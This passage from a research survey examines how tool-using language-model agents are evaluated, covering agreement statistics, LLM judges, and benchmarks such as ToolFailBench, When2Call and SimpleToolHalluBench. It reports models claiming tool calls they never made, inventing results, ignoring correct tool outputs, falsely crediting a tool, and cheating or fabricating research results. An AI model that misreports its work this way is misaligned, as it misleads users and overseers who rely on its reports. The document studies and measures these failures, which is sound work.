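Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate to expect by chance, given how often each scorer passes an answer. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. In Gurram's comparison, one side passed 24 of the 85 traces and the other passed 32. The chance that both would pass the same trace is (24/85) × (32/85) = 0.106, and the chance that both would fail it is (61/85) × (53/85) = 0.447. That makes pₑ about 0.554, so

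κ = (0.788 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554) ≈ 0.53

which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement. The correction can reverse a comparison. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), people and the automatic scorer agreed on task success in 89.5% of cases and on another label, the status of the run, in 90.7%. The kappas are 0.777 and 0.734, so the label with more raw agreement has the lower kappa.

Gurram checked the 18 disagreements against the gold outputs, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the human majority in none. The kappa of 0.53 is therefore weaker evidence against the validator than it would normally be. The annotators had worked from the same reference texts, which describe the task without giving its result, so they could tell whether an answer addressed the right topic but not whether its values came from the right tool call.

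This is good evidence that the annotators erred, but weaker evidence that the validator is reliable. Only one person adjudicated the disagreements, using the same gold outputs that the validator uses, and Gurram had looked at parts of the data while writing the validator's rules. An independent test would need annotators who can see the gold outputs before they give a verdict.

LLM judges varied widely in how well they matched the human verdicts. Gurram ran four OpenAI models with four prompts, for a total of 17 configurations, and kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 with a mean of 0.49. Changing only the prompt moved a single judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. The best prompt probably looks better than it is, because Gurram wrote it after inspecting the sample. Kappa also measures only agreement with the annotators, including where they were wrong. The substring heuristic had a kappa of −0.01, which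 is no better than chance.

An LLM judge does better with a narrow question. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice assistants, the judge received the exact value to look for, the tolerance and the relevant part of the conversation. The researchers compared its verdicts with a program's on 744 checks. Where the two disagreed, the judge was right 7 times and the program 8 times. The program's errors all came from parsing speech, while the judge's were missed evidence or inconsistent verdicts.

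Letting the judge write its own criteria makes scores less consistent. In LiveMCPBench, a model generates new scoring criteria for every task on every run. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran it 23 times with the same settings, the score for MiniMax-M2.7 ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread comes from the tested model, which also behaved differently from run to run. Even so, a difference of a few points between two models on a single run would mean very little.

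### One wrong argument, measured three ways

An unreliable instrument can also hide or reverse an effect. Gurram tested how much damage a single wrong argument does by having the same model attempt the same task twice. One attempt ran normally. In the other, Gurram replaced one argument of the model's first tool call with a wrong value of a valid type, such as a different city. The seven models in the table above produced 1,085 such pairs.

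| Instrument | Error rate without the wrong argument | Pairs wrong only with it | Pairs wrong only without it | Change in error rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 286 | 47 | +22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| Three LLM judges | 67.2% | 118 | 91 | +2.5 (−0.2 to 5.6) |
| Substring heuristic | 35.0% | 76 | 111 | −3.2 (−6.0 to −0.4) |

The two counts give the change in the error rate, which for the validator is (286 − 47) / 1,085, or 22.0 percentage points. The judges' verdicts changed almost as often in one direction as in the other, and the judges had already failed two thirds of the answers without the wrong argument. Answers score slightly better on the heuristic with a wrong argument. Gurram attributes this to an answer about the wrong city still containing other words from the reference, but that explains a lack of effect better than a reversed one.

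Only 22 of the 286 pairs depend on the argument check alone. This matters because the experiment changes an argument, so checking the arguments could by itself guarantee an effect. In 157 pairs, the trace failed because the model never repeated the call with the correct value, but in 135 of those, the answer also contained values that the gold output did not support.

Under the validator, the error rate rises more in the 376 pairs where the altered call ran without an error message, from 26.3% to 71.0%, an increase of 44.7 points. In the same pairs, it rises by 9.6 points under the judges and falls by 9.6 points under the heuristic. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash show almost no effect under the validator, but this is not evidence that they are robust, because their calls often failed or never ran and the wrong argument therefore seldom had any consequences.

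Under the validator, models failed 55.4% of the tasks they had solved under normal conditions. Gurram's earlier analysis of the experiment relied on the LLM judges and reported an increase of 3.4 points, which suggested that models usually notice a wrong argument or recover from it. Gurram has since withdrawn several conclusions from earlier versions of the paper.

### False alarms and accidental matches

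Checking an answer's numbers against the tool output is fast enough to do before the user sees the answer. Gurram tested a runtime monitor that takes about seven microseconds per trace. It withholds an answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool output. With GPT-4o-mini on 600 tasks, the number check withheld 62 answers. In a control run without the monitor, only 24% of the answers to those 62 tasks were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, so withholding the same number of answers at random would have caught more errors on average.

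Part of the reason is that the text pattern counted the "1." and "2." of a numbered list and the parts of a date such as 2026-11-10 as results. The 24% comes from the substring heuristic, so it is a rough figure. The monitor as a whole still did worse than chance when Gurram scored it with the validator. Of the 186 answers it withheld, 100 were wrong in the control run, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 130 wrong answers.

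The number check also misses some errors, such as a temperature copied correctly but for the wrong city. A false number can match an unrelated value by chance. Suppose a tool's output contains 100 numbers scattered at random between 1 and 1,000, with uniform density on a logarithmic scale. A made-up number in that range has about a one in four chance of falling within 1% of one of them. With a tolerance of 5%, the chance is about three in four.

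Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often unsupported numbers match unrelated values in the files of research agents, which can contain thousands of values. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers written by agents running on models such as Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Of these, 53 were results without proper support, and 47 of those appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but the matching value in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds. Plain matching accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. It also accepted 88% of the reported numbers that the researchers had deliberately altered.

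Their own checker compares words as well as values. Let C be the set of words around a number in the paper and E the set of words that label a recorded value, such as its column heading and file name. The score for a possible match is

s = |C ∩ E| / ( √|C ∪ E| × √|C| )

The score is high when the two sets share many words and low when a long, general label shares only a few. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the original only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered version. For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". That match scored 0.38 and passed. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 recorded values. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so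 the checker did not certify the result.

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, annotators traced 78 to the right source. The annotators could consult the files. Two of them labelled the same 48 numbers and reached a kappa of 0.89, up from 0.75 before one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules. But the checker certifies only about a third of the numbers that have a source. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in the other). Some of these failed because their sentence contained several figures, which diluted the overlap in words. Flagging every uncertified number as a hallucination would therefore be wrong more often than right.

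Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite weakness when the researchers gave it the same evidence as the annotators. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Of the numbers the researchers had not used to tune any method, the model and the checker both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

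## Answers that report a computation that was never run

Checking a number against a tool's output only works if the tool ran. A model may write "I ran this through the calculator and got 1,199.10 dollars" without having called the calculator. This is fabricated tool use, and the user cannot detect it from the answer, because the sentence would read the same after a real call.

Evaluators can detect a reported computation that was never run by checking the trace, provided that the record of calls comes from the harness's log, since a model can write a tool call, and even a result, as part of its own text. A model that skips the calculator and doesn't claim to have used it has not fabricated anything, although the skip would count towards a skip rate like the one in ToolFailBench.

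### How the answer gets ahead of the tool

The harness in Gurram's experiments shows how this can happen. It used a format called ReAct, in which the model writes its tool calls as ordinary text. For the loan question, a proper run would go like this:

1. The model writes a line that begins with "Action:" and names the calculator and the expression.
2. The harness halts the model, runs the calculator and adds 1,199.10 to the text.
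3. The model reads the result and writes a line that begins with "Final Answer:".

Step 2 depends on the harness stopping the model after it writes the action. Developers can do this with a stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the model's output, but Gurram's harness had none. A model could therefore write the action and then continue to a final answer, using whatever result seemed likely. When the harness searched the text, it gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the action.

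Gurram collected 1,350 traces from nine proprietary models, and 469 of these contained no executed tool call. In 462 of the 469, the model had written the tool call and the final answer together, so it answered before the tool could run.

### Fabrication rates for 13 models

Gurram used a fixed rule to count fabricated tool use. A trace counts if no tool returned anything but the answer still asserts a result or an action that depends on a tool. Refusals, empty answers, placeholders and statements of intent do not count. The table gives the rates under this rule for the nine proprietary models and four open ones, next to the rates from an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

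| Model | Traces | With a tool call (%) | Fabricated, by rule (%) | Fabricated, by judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 37.0 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 5.0 | 38.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 59.5 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 76.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 61.0 | 17.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 40.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 85.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
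| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 86.0 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 88.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 70.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 99.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule's rates are best read as lower bounds. Among the 734 traces without a call, the judge also flagged 96.4% of those that the rule flagged, but the rule missed about a third of those that the judge flagged. The rule also does not cover runs in which one call was executed and the answer reports a second one that was not. Gurram had no human labels for these traces, so the judge's rates are also provisional.

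A model's fabrication rate is the share of traces in which it makes no call, multiplied by the share of those in which it invents a result. GPT-4o-mini made no call in 120 of 200 traces, and the judge found an invented result in 29 of them. GPT-4.1-mini made no call in 30 traces, and the judge found an invented result in 28 of them. Their overall rates are almost identical, at 14.5% and 14.0%, but GPT-4.1-mini is far more likely to invent a result when it makes no call.

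### How much depends on the interface

The same model can behave quite differently in another harness. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of traces in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% under native function calling, where the call is a structured message instead of a line of text. Gurram gives only the call rates for this comparison. But at most 6.5% of the native traces can be fabricated under the rule, since the rest contain a call, compared with at least 17% in the original harness.

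This result comes from one model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and the interface does not fully explain it. Gemini-2.0-Flash almost never called a tool, but GPT-4o called one in all 50 of its traces in the same harness. Still, a published fabrication rate describes a model together with its harness. Gurram expects that native function calling, a stop sequence after the action, or a rule rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted action would remove much of the problem.

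Whether the tools are simulated seems to matter less. In a pilot, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including a calculator and a Python interpreter. The fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a change of −2.2 percentage points (95% interval −5.6 to +1.2) that could easily be chance. These rates are hard to compare with those in the table because the pilot counted every confident answer without a successful tool call as fabricated, even if the model had simply done the sum without the calculator.

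### Execution receipts

The signed receipts that Basu proposed automate the search for an executed call. The harness gives the model an identifier for each receipt, and the model must attach an identifier to every claim it attributes to a tool. A program then looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error. The system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never ran, while a search for suspicious text patterns detected 20%. The system wrongly flagged 4% of the answers without errors.

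These figures need some caution because they are not quite consistent. The test set has 200 cases for each of six kinds of error, so the overall detection rate should be the average of the six rates, 87.2%, but Basu reports 91%. Also, 94.2% of 200 is 188.4 answers, and a single run can only give a whole number.

Real fabrications may also be harder to catch than inserted ones. Basu inserted fabrications by adding a reference to a nonexistent call, while a model might just write "I calculated this" and cite nothing. The system then depends on the model labelling its claims as instructed, which Claude models did about 92% of the time and open models about 85%. If the labels are missing, the program treats the whole answer as ungrounded, which is safe but will flag many good answers.

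A receipt proves only that a call took place and returned a particular result. The answer of 1,687.71 dollars, computed for a 15-year loan instead of a 30-year one, would still have a valid receipt. The method also requires the harness to run the tools itself. When an outside agent does the work and its calls are hidden from the harness, Basu repeats the calculation and compares the results.

### When2Call and its three kinds of hallucination

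Other researchers use "tool hallucination" for an error that happens earlier, when the model decides what to do. *StateMirror* (2026) defines a hallucinated tool call as one based on a false assumption about the files or programs the model is working with. Such calls occurred in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents, and in 32.3% of the runs that solved their task. The model actually makes these calls, so the figures don't measure how often models invent results.

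*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) separates three kinds of hallucination. Its test has 3,652 questions that require a tool, each with four prepared responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and a statement that the model cannot answer. For open models, the response to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. A confusion matrix shows how often the model chose each response, with one row for each correct choice. This is the matrix for Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, a model from 2024.

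| Correct response | Questions | Chose direct answer | Chose tool call | Chose follow-up question | Chose "cannot answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 1,295 | 11 | 1,116 | 167 | 1 |
| Follow-up question | 1,062 | 12 | 365 | 684 | 1 |
| Cannot answer | 1,295 | 162 | 478 | 599 | 56 |

Every response in the "direct answer" column counts as answer hallucination. None of the questions can be answered without a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong. The column totals 185, or 5.1% of all questions.

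Parameter hallucination counts only the cases where the model called the tool when it should have asked for missing information. This happened on 365 of 1,062 questions (34.4%). For example, a user might leave out the length of a loan, and the model might fill in 30 years without asking.

Tool hallucination means calling a tool that does not exist. This matrix does not show its rate, because the rows combine questions that offered tools with questions that offered none. Ross and colleagues calculate the rate separately, using the 258 questions that offered no tools. Qwen 2.5 72B chose a tool call on 23% of these questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did on 57%. Llama 3.1 70B also had a parameter hallucination rate of 95%.

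ToolBeHonest, a 2024 test, measured tool hallucination only indirectly. Models had to answer whether a task could be solved with the tools provided, and a wrong "yes" implied that the model had hallucinated a tool that could solve it.

Ross and colleagues let GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Turbo write their own responses and had an LLM judge sort them into the four types. The tool hallucination rates were 26%, 41% and 22%, respectively. This version used a smaller question set, in which only 18 questions offered no tool, so the differences in rates are weak evidence of which model hallucinates tools least.

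Training can sharply reduce tool hallucination, but it can also make a model less likely to use the tools it has. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo-Minitron model to prefer the correct response over a wrong one, and its tool hallucination rate fell from 19% to 1.2%. However, on the 1,295 questions where a tool call was correct, the model chose one 992 times, down from 1,261 before the training.

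### Training for reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers strengthen this habit with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes tool hallucination more common. Its benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two settings based on 296 tools. In the no-tool setting, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the harness provides none. In the distractor setting, the harness provides only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1, labels each response, and the hallucination rate is the share it flags.

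In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and then call tools. Its hallucination rate in the no-tool setting rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. They also compared existing models with and without added reasoning, either by turning on a "thinking" mode or by using a version trained to reason, such as one trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and source of the added reasoning | No tool: without → with (%) | Distractor: without → with (%) |
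|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 34.8 → 90.2 | 54.7 → 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, distilled | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi-K2, thinking version | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

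The rates rise in every comparison, but by very different amounts. For Qwen3-8B, the no-tool increase is 4 responses out of 296, which could be chance. For Kimi-K2, by far the largest model here, it is about 10 responses. The largest increases come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, but the smaller Qwen3-4B also rose from 3.4% to 29.4% in the no-tool setting.

To test whether reasoning was responsible, Yin and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning without asking the model to write any reasoning. The no-tool rate then rose only to 41.4%. They conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. However, the model that reasoned also learned far more from the same training. Its average reward on the practice tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model reached only 0.28. The difference in hallucination might therefore reflect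 how thoroughly each model had learned to call tools. But training the same model on school mathematics problems without tools also raised both hallucination rates, which counts against that explanation.

Telling the trained model not to use tools it had not been given only reduced the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest responses reduced the rate to 55.8%, but its reward on the practice tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

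### What these tests imply for numerical questions

The two settings in SimpleToolHalluBench fit some numerical questions much better than others. Yin and colleagues removed every request that a model could even partly answer from its own knowledge and told the judge to count any direct answer as a hallucination. That is reasonable for a question about the current time in a particular village. But a model without a calculator could work out the loan payment of 1,199.10 by hand, and the judge would have to label this correct answer a hallucination. Ross and colleagues filtered out calculation questions for the same reason, so neither test measures how often a model falsely claims to have calculated something.

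The hallucination rates also include responses that report no result. When a user asked for a different driving route, one model called a tool that calibrates the car's sensors. The judge counted this as a hallucination, but the model had made a real request for the wrong tool, and the request is visible in the trace. A rate of 100% in the distractor setting therefore doesn't mean that the model invented a result every time. In the no-tool setting, some responses do match the fabrications that Gurram counted. When asked to look up a restaurant with a tool it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

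The findings are more relevant to numbers that a model cannot work out, such as today's exchange rate or a reading from an instrument. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a system for designing changes to genomes, includes a test that gives models from three families 70 requests for quantities that only a tool can supply. A fixed program counts any concrete number in the relevant field as a fabrication and accepts "unknown" or a refusal. Every request was designed to tempt the model into inventing a number, so the fabrication rates are upper bounds and do not describe ordinary use. When the tools are connected, the rate is zero by construction because the system copies their results into the answer.

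### Reports on newer models

The evidence for stronger models is less detailed. In 2025, Transluce reported that a prerelease version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code when it had no tool for doing so. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World. That wording could include invented tool results, but it gives no rate.

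According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model avoided hallucination on 84.8% of prompts that asked for a capability it had not been given, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier Claude models had often responded to such prompts by making up both a tool call and its result.

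## Correct tool results that the model ignores

In result ignoring, a model calls the right tool and receives the right value but answers with a different one. In the loan example, the calculator returns 1,199.10, but the model reports 1,250 dollars. The trace contains a genuine call, so a checker can find the error only by comparing the answer with the tool's output.

That comparison reveals little when the model has memorized the value, since an answer of 1,199.10 could come from the calculator or from memory. To find out which, a tester has to make the calculator's output differ from the memorized value.

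### Tasks that set the tool against memory

Soni built ToolFailBench around disagreements between a tool's result and what a model is likely to remember. In one example, a model's training data suggest a share price of about $180, and the stock-price tool returns $247.83. A model that answers $247.83 has used the tool's result, while one that answers $180 has probably relied on memory. The second inference is weaker because Soni estimated the remembered values instead of querying the models for them. An answer of $212, which matches neither value, also counts as ignoring the result.

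The design suits quantities that change over time, such as prices, because a surprising value like $247.83 could well be right. But a calculator that returned anything except 1,199.10 for the loan would be broken, and a model would have good reason to reject its output.

ToolFailBench has 1,000 questions, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 questions require a tool and 50 are controls that the model should answer directly from general knowledge. Each field has nine simulated tools.

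A run has two steps. In the first, the model receives the question and the tools, and may make a call. If the call is valid, the harness adds the prepared value to the conversation. In the second, the model writes its final answer, with further calls blocked. This separates whether the model calls a tool from how it uses the result, but it also prevents the model from querying the tool again to check a value, as it often could in practice.

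Every answer receives one label, and the labels produce six rates.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tool use | The model called the expected tool and used the returned data | 750 tool tasks |
| Tool skip | The model made no valid call | 750 tool tasks |
| Result ignoring | The model made the call, but the answer does not reflect the returned data | 750 tool tasks |
| Output fabrication | The model made the call but added invented data, such as a date or an identifier | 750 tool tasks |
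| Unnecessary tool use | The model called a tool for a control question | 250 controls |
| Control accuracy | The model answered a control question correctly without a tool | 250 controls |

The first four rates add up to 100%.

Three raters vote on each label. One is a fixed program that searches the answer for the value the tool returned. It can miss the value in a faithful answer that words it differently, so Soni added two LLM judges, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7. The Qwen judge follows a decision tree, and the GLM judge has to find evidence in the trace before it chooses a label. The majority label is used unless all three disagree, which happened in 1.5% of cases. The program's label is used in those cases. The two judges together overruled the program in 8.4% of cases.

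### Results for 19 models

Soni tested 19 models in 2026, all weaker than the best of December 2026. The table shows nine of them, with rates in percent.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Fabricated output | Unnecessary call (controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.68 | 12.08 | 4.43 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33 | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
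| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00 | 18.57 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.84 | 17.45 | 4.30 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 77.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 98.39 |

For 18 of the 19 models, skipping the tool call was the most common failure. Grok-4.3 skipped the call nearly seven times as often as it ignored a result. Apart from the two Llama models, no model ignored results in more than 5.48% of the tool tasks.

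Models with almost the same clean-use rate can fail in different ways. The rates for Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini are 0.2 points apart, but GPT-5.4-Mini ignored results about eight times as often and skipped fewer calls. To improve Qwen3.6-27B, a developer would work on getting it to call the tool, since it nearly always used the results it received.

The Llama models called tools for most of the control questions, which did not require them. Model size does not explain this, since Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are almost the same size but their control accuracy is 8.91% and 98.00%, respectively. Frequent tool calls also did not make the Llama models better at using the results.

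### Rates per task and rates per call

The ignore rates above are shares of all tool tasks, including those in which the model made no call and therefore had no result to ignore. For Llama-3.1-8B, the published percentages correspond to 746 labelled tasks:

- 154 with a skipped call
- 227 with an ignored result
- 12 with fabricated output
- 353 with clean use

Dividing the ignored results by all tasks gives 227 / 746 = 30.4%. Only 746 − 154 = 592 tasks got past the call, so the rate among those is 227 / 592 = 38.3%. The same conversion works from the published rates alone:

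ignored per call = ignored per task / (1 − skip rate)

Dividing Grok-4.3's ignore rate per task, 1.74%, by the share of tasks in which it called a tool, 0.882, gives an ignore rate per call of 2.0%. The two rates differ more when a model skips more calls. A model that called a tool once in 750 tasks and ignored the result would have an ignore rate of 0.13% per task and 100% per call.

The choice of denominator can also change which of two models has the higher rate. QwQ-32B ignored results in 3.07% of tasks and Qwen3.5-9B in 2.82%. Per call, the rates are 3.66% and 3.84%, and the order reverses because Qwen3.5-9B skipped more calls. These two models differ by only a couple of tasks, so neither order means much, but the same reversal could occur with larger gaps. The rate per task is the better guide to how often users would meet the problem, while the rate per call is better for comparing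 how reliably models use a result once they have it.

### What the ignore rate includes

Under the judges' instructions, a tool result counts as ignored when the model replaces it with a remembered value, but also when the answer is empty or too general to contain the returned data. An ignore rate is therefore an upper limit on how often models replace the tool's value with a remembered one.

The result-ignoring label is also less certain than the other labels for tool tasks. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, is 0.53 for result ignoring and 0.69 for all labels together. Agreement is lowest (0.51) in finance, where ignoring seems most common. The median ignore rate is 12.24% in finance (about 18 of 150 tasks) and 0.68% in cybersecurity (about one in 150). These medians cover 17 models, excluding the two Llamas. They come from the program alone, so some of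 the finance cases may be faithful answers in a format the program did not recognise.

Soni suggests that finance is harder because models have plausible expectations about share prices and company values, which conflict with the tool's output. This explanation is reasonable, but the test does not isolate it, because the gap could also depend on how far each prepared value is from what a particular model learned.

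The models also had unusually firm instructions to trust the tool. Soni's finance prompt says that "the tool return is ground truth" and forbids replacing it with a remembered value, even if the tool's value looks wrong. A model with a less explicit prompt might ignore more results. But ordinary tools seldom return values chosen to contradict the model's memory, so conflicts should be rarer in normal use.

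### Asking for the model's own answer first

A stricter test establishes what the model remembers before showing it the tool output. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 542 factual questions on topics such as people, places and dates. Each model first gave its best guess without a tool. It then saw the same question with a tool call and a result that the researchers had supplied. The cases relevant to ignored results are those where the model's guess was wrong and the tool result was right.

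In these cases, four small models from 2024 gave the tool's answer between 86.0% and 93.1% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest rate, failing to follow a correct tool in 6.9% of cases. The 38.3% that ToolFailBench reports for Llama-3.1-8B is more than five times as high.

Several differences between the tests could account for this. The models in MemToC did not have to choose among nine tools, and the results were short facts such as a name or a date. Small changes in wording also had an effect. When Varlamov and colleagues removed the standard prompt's statement that the model could not call the tool again, Llama followed a correct tool 9.3 percentage points less often (95% interval 4.8 to 13.8), although the statement gives no information about whether the tool is reliable. An ignore rate therefore depends on the prompt and task as well as the model, much as a fabrication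 rate depends on the harness as well as the model.

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, define a rate with the same restriction. They ask a model each question twice, once with instructions to use only its memory and once with instructions to use only its tools. If the answers conflict, the model has to choose. Their "memory bias" is

P(final answer wrong | tool-based answer right, memory-based answer wrong)

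Ignoring a correct tool result lowers accuracy only when the model's answer from memory is wrong. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the tool-based answer was right and the memory-based one wrong on 7.2% of questions, so choosing memory every time would have lowered its accuracy by at most 7.2 percentage points. Conflicts between the two answers were most common in mathematics and science, where a small error in an unaided calculation is enough to produce one.

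### When the model's reasoning contradicts its code

In mathematics, the value that competes with the tool result often comes from the model's own reasoning. Some models alternate between written reasoning and Python code, which the harness runs, and the answer they reach in writing can differ from the code's output.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give the example of a parabola, y = x²/2 − 9. The problem asks for a², where a is the smallest distance from the origin to the curve. The squared distance to a point on the curve is

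x² + (x²/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81, with u = x²

This is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 64 − 128 + 81 = 17. The model's code returned 17, but its written reasoning had arrived at 18, and it answered 18. (The value 18 is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis, which are close to the nearest points but not the nearest.)

Xu and colleagues had a language model review more than 32,000 solutions by open models for conflicts between the reasoning and the code's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained such a conflict. In more than half of the conflicts, the model that wrote the solution kept the answer from its reasoning. The code may also have been wrong, so these figures don't show how often the model should have used the code's output.

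A narrower label, "Tool Ignored", covers wrong answers in solutions where the code had returned the correct result. It applied to at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four sets of problems. This figure is a share of errors, which makes it look large next to those from ToolFailBench. If a model gets 45% of its problems wrong and 15% of those errors are "Tool Ignored", the label applies to about 7% of all problems.

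Even so, 7% would be higher than the ignore rate of most models in ToolFailBench. One likely reason is that a model cannot derive today's share price, but it can work through a problem about a parabola and produce a detailed argument for the wrong answer. The prompts also differ. The prompt for the SimpleTIR models, which Xu and colleagues also tested, describes the code's output as auxiliary and adds that "you can choose to believe or not believe it", whereas Soni's prompt forbids the model from making that choice.

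The label may also include other faults, because the reviewing model had to decide whether the code's output was correct but not why the final answer differed from it. A solution that relied on the 17 but miscopied it would have received the same label.

### Answers computed before the call

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes examining a model's internals during one such conflict. The tool had incorrectly returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose answer was 491. The model gave the correct answer but falsely attributed it to the tool.

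The researchers used an attribution graph, which traces how a model's internal features contribute to its next token. The tool output activated a feature for numbers ending in 92. A competing feature, for numbers ending in 91, came from an answer the model had computed while processing the question, before it called the tool. The earlier answer had the stronger effect on the final token.

This is a single case, but it suggests how a model might ignore a correct result without weighing the evidence and rejecting the tool. If the early answer had been wrong and the tool right, the same competition could have produced an error like the 18 in the parabola problem.

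Models that reason in words before running code have more chances to reach an answer that conflicts with the tool's result. *CoRT* (2025) describes models that work through a complex calculation by hand, run code to verify it, and then recheck the code's output by hand, a habit it calls "code result distrust". Its remedy was to interrupt the manual work with a hint to use Python and to remove from the training data solutions that showed these habits.

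### A confidence rule for trusting code

Telling a model always to accept tool output would lead it to accept incorrect results as well. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that 14 models adopted deliberately altered code outputs in 35.5% of cases on average. Xu and colleagues therefore try to predict which outputs to trust. Their method, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its code.

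For each of the n tokens in a block of code, the method takes the highest probability that the model gave to any candidate for that position. The confidence score is the geometric mean of these values:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If C is at least 0.96, the harness inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that expresses great confidence in the code and says to believe its result. If C is lower, the inserted sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or reconsidering the approach. The model sees the output in both cases.

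The geometric mean gives more weight to low-probability tokens than the ordinary average does. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, 90 with a probability of 0.99 and 10 with a probability of 0.70. The ordinary average is 0.961, which would pass, but the geometric mean is 0.956, so the model receives the instruction to reconsider.

Xu and colleagues tested the rule on eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose for every model, by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The rule also reduced the share of errors labelled "Tool Ignored", but some remained because the models sometimes ignored the inserted sentence too. The rule requires no further training, and any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked about equally well.

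The gains were uneven, however. ReTool-32B improved the most, from 61.7% to 69.2%, but 5.2 of its 7.5 points came from two competition sets with only 30 and 40 problems. SimpleTIR-7B's accuracy rose by 16.6 points on the Minerva problems, from 30.1% to 46.7%, but by only 1.1 to 3.3 points on the other four sets. A more consistent pattern would be stronger evidence that the method corrects one general fault.

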